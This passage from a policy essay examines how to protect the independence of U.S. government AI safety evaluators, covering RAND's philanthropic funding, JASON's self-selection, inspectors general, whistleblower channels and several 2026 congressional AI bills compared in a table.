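Secrecy makes it more valuable for a lab to hire the institute's testers, who know which questions the government asks and which failures it considers serious. They can't lawfully pass on classified details, but they can help a new employer prepare without doing so. A cooling-off period of six months or a year would give the institute time to change its tests, though it might have to pay people to wait because private salaries are so high.

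### RAND and its donors

The argument over private money has centred on RAND. In December 2023 Politico reported that the think tank had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity, and that its staff had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, as people in Open Philanthropy's circle had wanted. Critics said that a billionaire's worries about catastrophe were drawing attention away from harms already happening, and that the resulting rules might suit the large labs.

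RAND defended its work as independent, saying in essence that officials had asked for its advice and that its research standards apply whoever pays. It names the funders in its reports and sends the reports to reviewers before publication. Its president, Jason Matheny, also sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, and left that month to avoid a conflict of interest.

RAND has a fairly good answer to the charge that its donor bought results. The grants were public and made up only about 4% of RAND's yearly income, and nobody pointed to a finding that RAND had changed for the donor. Its answer is weaker on the choice of subject, because a donor who pays for research on engineered viruses gets that research, however honest the researchers are. Members of the House Science Committee from both parties raised a related concern that month, when NIST was planning to work with RAND. They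 told NIST that AI safety findings were often self-referential and asked how it would choose whom to fund.

Philanthropic funding is widespread in the field. Transformer, which has covered CAISI's troubles closely, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it relies on donations, and companies have given it computing credits.

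For secret work, the government would do better to let donors pay for general needs such as training or equipment, but not for individual tests. A reader who distrusts a classified summary can't check its argument, as they could with a published RAND report, and can at most check who paid for the work.

### How JASON keeps its distance

JASON, the group of academics with security clearances, protects its independence by choosing its own members. Its few dozen members spend part of each summer on studies that government agencies request. An agency chooses the question and pays for the study, but it can't put a friendly expert on the panel. Most members are professors with permanent university jobs, so if they lost the JASON work they would lose a summer's pay but still have their careers.

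Pentagon offices have twice tested this arrangement by ending their support for JASON. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding the group after it refused to admit three people DARPA had picked. Another Pentagon office took JASON on within months. In March 2019 the office then in charge told MITRE, which manages JASON's contract, that the work would stop at the end of April. The Pentagon said it now needed only one study, so a contract for many no longer made economic sense. Representative Jim Cooper revealed the decision at a hearing, and within weeks the NNSA had arranged a temporary contract to keep the group going.

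The official explanation may be true, since nothing public connects the decision to a particular study. The decision still shows that an office can nearly close an independent group without criticising its work. JASON survived because the nuclear weapons agency also wanted its advice. Most advisers have no second agency to support them. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the government has dismissed hundreds of volunteer experts since President Trump took office.

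A drawback of self-selection is that people tend to choose others like themselves, and for decades JASON's members were overwhelmingly male physicists. A similar group for AI could let existing members choose newcomers from a list that universities and scientific societies draw up.

### Protections on paper and in practice

Establishing an evaluator by law makes it harder to abolish but doesn't guarantee that it can do its job. Congress created the Pentagon's weapons-testing office in 1983, and the defense secretary still cut most of its staff. The British AI institute has no statute and has published more than CAISI. Good political support can substitute for a statute for a while, although ministers could close the institute as easily as they renamed it.

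Fixed terms have a mixed record too. The head of the GAO serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early, by impeachment or joint resolution, which makes the GAO unusually safe from the president. The FBI's director has a 10-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. In recent years the Supreme Court has also narrowed Congress's power to protect executive officials from dismissal. A fixed term for CAISI's director would at least make a removal after four days look abnormal. If Congress wants a director the president can't remove, it would be safer to put some of the testing in the legislative branch.

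Money from outside the yearly budget helps an evaluator only if its head is willing to spend it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't lose them when Congress fails to act. But in February 2025 its acting director told the Fed that the bureau needed no more money that quarter. Several funders would be better protection than one long grant, because an official who wanted to stop the work would have to persuade the others. But if all the funders are federal departments under one president, they can all withdraw their support at once.

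Inspectors general audit departments from the inside and report to Congress as well as to the department's head. They can read secrets, which makes them useful for evaluating work that cannot be published. But the defense secretary can stop an audit on national security grounds if he tells Congress. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled the firings unlawful that September but did not reinstate the inspectors.

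The rule that superiors may not alter a report has worked fairly well. Congress applies it to the yearly assessments of nuclear weapons and to the reports of the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers within the Internal Revenue Service. By law, the advocate's reports go directly to Congress without prior review by anyone at the service, the Treasury or the White House budget office, and they regularly embarrass the service. The rule is easy to adopt, and it can cover classified findings because the reports can go to cleared members only. It can't stop an author who expects to be fired from writing a timid report, so it works best when the author also has some job security.

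### Reporting a secret problem

An NSA analyst who sees a supervisor delete the worst result from a report on a new model can't lawfully tell a journalist. But under a 1998 law, intelligence staff and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. An analyst who wants to approach the committees in person normally has to tell the agency first and follow its instructions for protecting classified information.

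The best-known use of this route came in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it after the Justice Department advised that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, and they received it after weeks of public pressure. The route worked because Atkinson was willing to risk his job, and Trump fired him the following April.

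The legal procedure for reporting an "urgent concern" may fit AI testing badly. An urgent concern has to involve something like a serious problem in an intelligence activity, and testing a company's model may not count as one. The law also excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so a supervisor who deleted the worst test result could say that it was only a disagreement with the evaluator about how dangerous the model was.

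CAISI's staff are ordinary civil servants, so they can take classified evidence of wrongdoing to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees. People inside AI companies are in a different position because the secrets they know mostly belong to their employer. The draft Great American AI Act would protect company employees who speak up, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Congress should also specify that suppressing or altering a safety finding is a reportable abuse, whichever agency ran the test.

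### The bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law, has gone furthest. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June. But none of the 11 AI bills that committees cleared over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and need a sponsor to reintroduce them.

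The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would do less to protect independence than its aim suggests. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the center's director, who would have no fixed term. Companies could still refuse to take part. The director "may" publish evaluations and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The power to publish would have helped the center argue its case when officials stopped its reports, but officials could replace a director who insisted on publishing. The center would have to report to Congress every year on its budget and goals, but not on how many models it tested or how many failed.

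The center would also be short of money and staff. The draft authorizes $20 million a year, about a quarter of what the British institute has, and lets the center hire no more than 15 technical experts on special pay. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the cap on experts, then withdrew both. The center's legal basis would expire after five years.

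The draft protects companies' secrets thoroughly. Whatever a developer gives the center would be exempt from Freedom of Information requests, and the center couldn't publish it without the developer's consent. No government could use it to regulate the activity it describes. Developers would probably share more on these terms. But a company might claim that test results are its own information because the center got them by running the company's model. Congress could prevent this by stating that the center's findings about a company's model belong to the government. The exemption also doesn't cover test questions that the center's staff write, which need protection at least as much.

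Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went further in their draft of the Great American AI Act. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and authorize $100 million a year for it, according to LawAI, a legal research group. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office, describes a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary and fees paid by large developers and auditors. Fees would make the center less dependent on Congress and somewhat more on the industry. Setting the fees by a fixed formula would help, because no company could then threaten to pay less after a bad report.

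The best idea in the Trahan-Obernolte draft is to give restricted results more than one government reader. State attorneys general could choose to receive all the non-public information from audits and would share the power to enforce the law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that this is "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure". If the White House tried to suppress an audit, a state such as California could still have the results and act on them. More readers also make leaks more likely, so this suits company secrets better than weapons data. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the provisions on CAISI would expire after three years. According to Transformer, the draft also blocked many state AI laws, which left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

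The two sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes how a new under secretary at Commerce would license private auditors. The GAO would report each year on whether the auditors had stayed independent of the AI industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. This is a good provision because the GAO doesn't answer to the president and has experience handling secrets. But the July bill did little to set up the office meant to run the program, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

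Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license for each advanced model and rely on outside verification organisations. But in September Schiff (2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican published as a discussion draft on 2 December, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

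| Bill | Who tests | What can stop a release | Main risk to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, if the company agrees | Nothing in the bill | The company can refuse, and the secretary can replace the director |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private auditors | Companies need not follow the auditors' advice | Fees from the industry; provisions expire after three years |
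| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors | An emergency order from Commerce | Auditors may want repeat business, and have no binding federal standards to apply |
| MONITOR Act | Outside verification organisations | Refusal of a license | Officials can favour or punish a company through its license |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | Evaluators may grow close to their hosts; the secretary may overrule them |

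Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newest bills. It deals best with access, because evaluators who work on site don't need an invitation. They would test models even before a company used them internally, when an outside auditor might not know the models existed. Violations would carry civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

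Evaluators who work inside a company may lose their independence from it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept examiners inside the big banks before the 2008 financial crisis. A review it commissioned afterwards, by David Beim of Columbia University, found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, tries to prevent this by moving them after at most about seven years. AI evaluators should probably move between labs every year or two, since a lab can change a great deal in that time and evaluators could compare what they saw at different labs.

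The bill would also leave the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet. Someone accountable should decide whether to ban a product. But the evaluators need a way to record their own conclusion before the secretary decides. Otherwise, a secretary who ignored them could later say that they had raised no objection.

The secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the evaluators might not arrive until the end of 2028.
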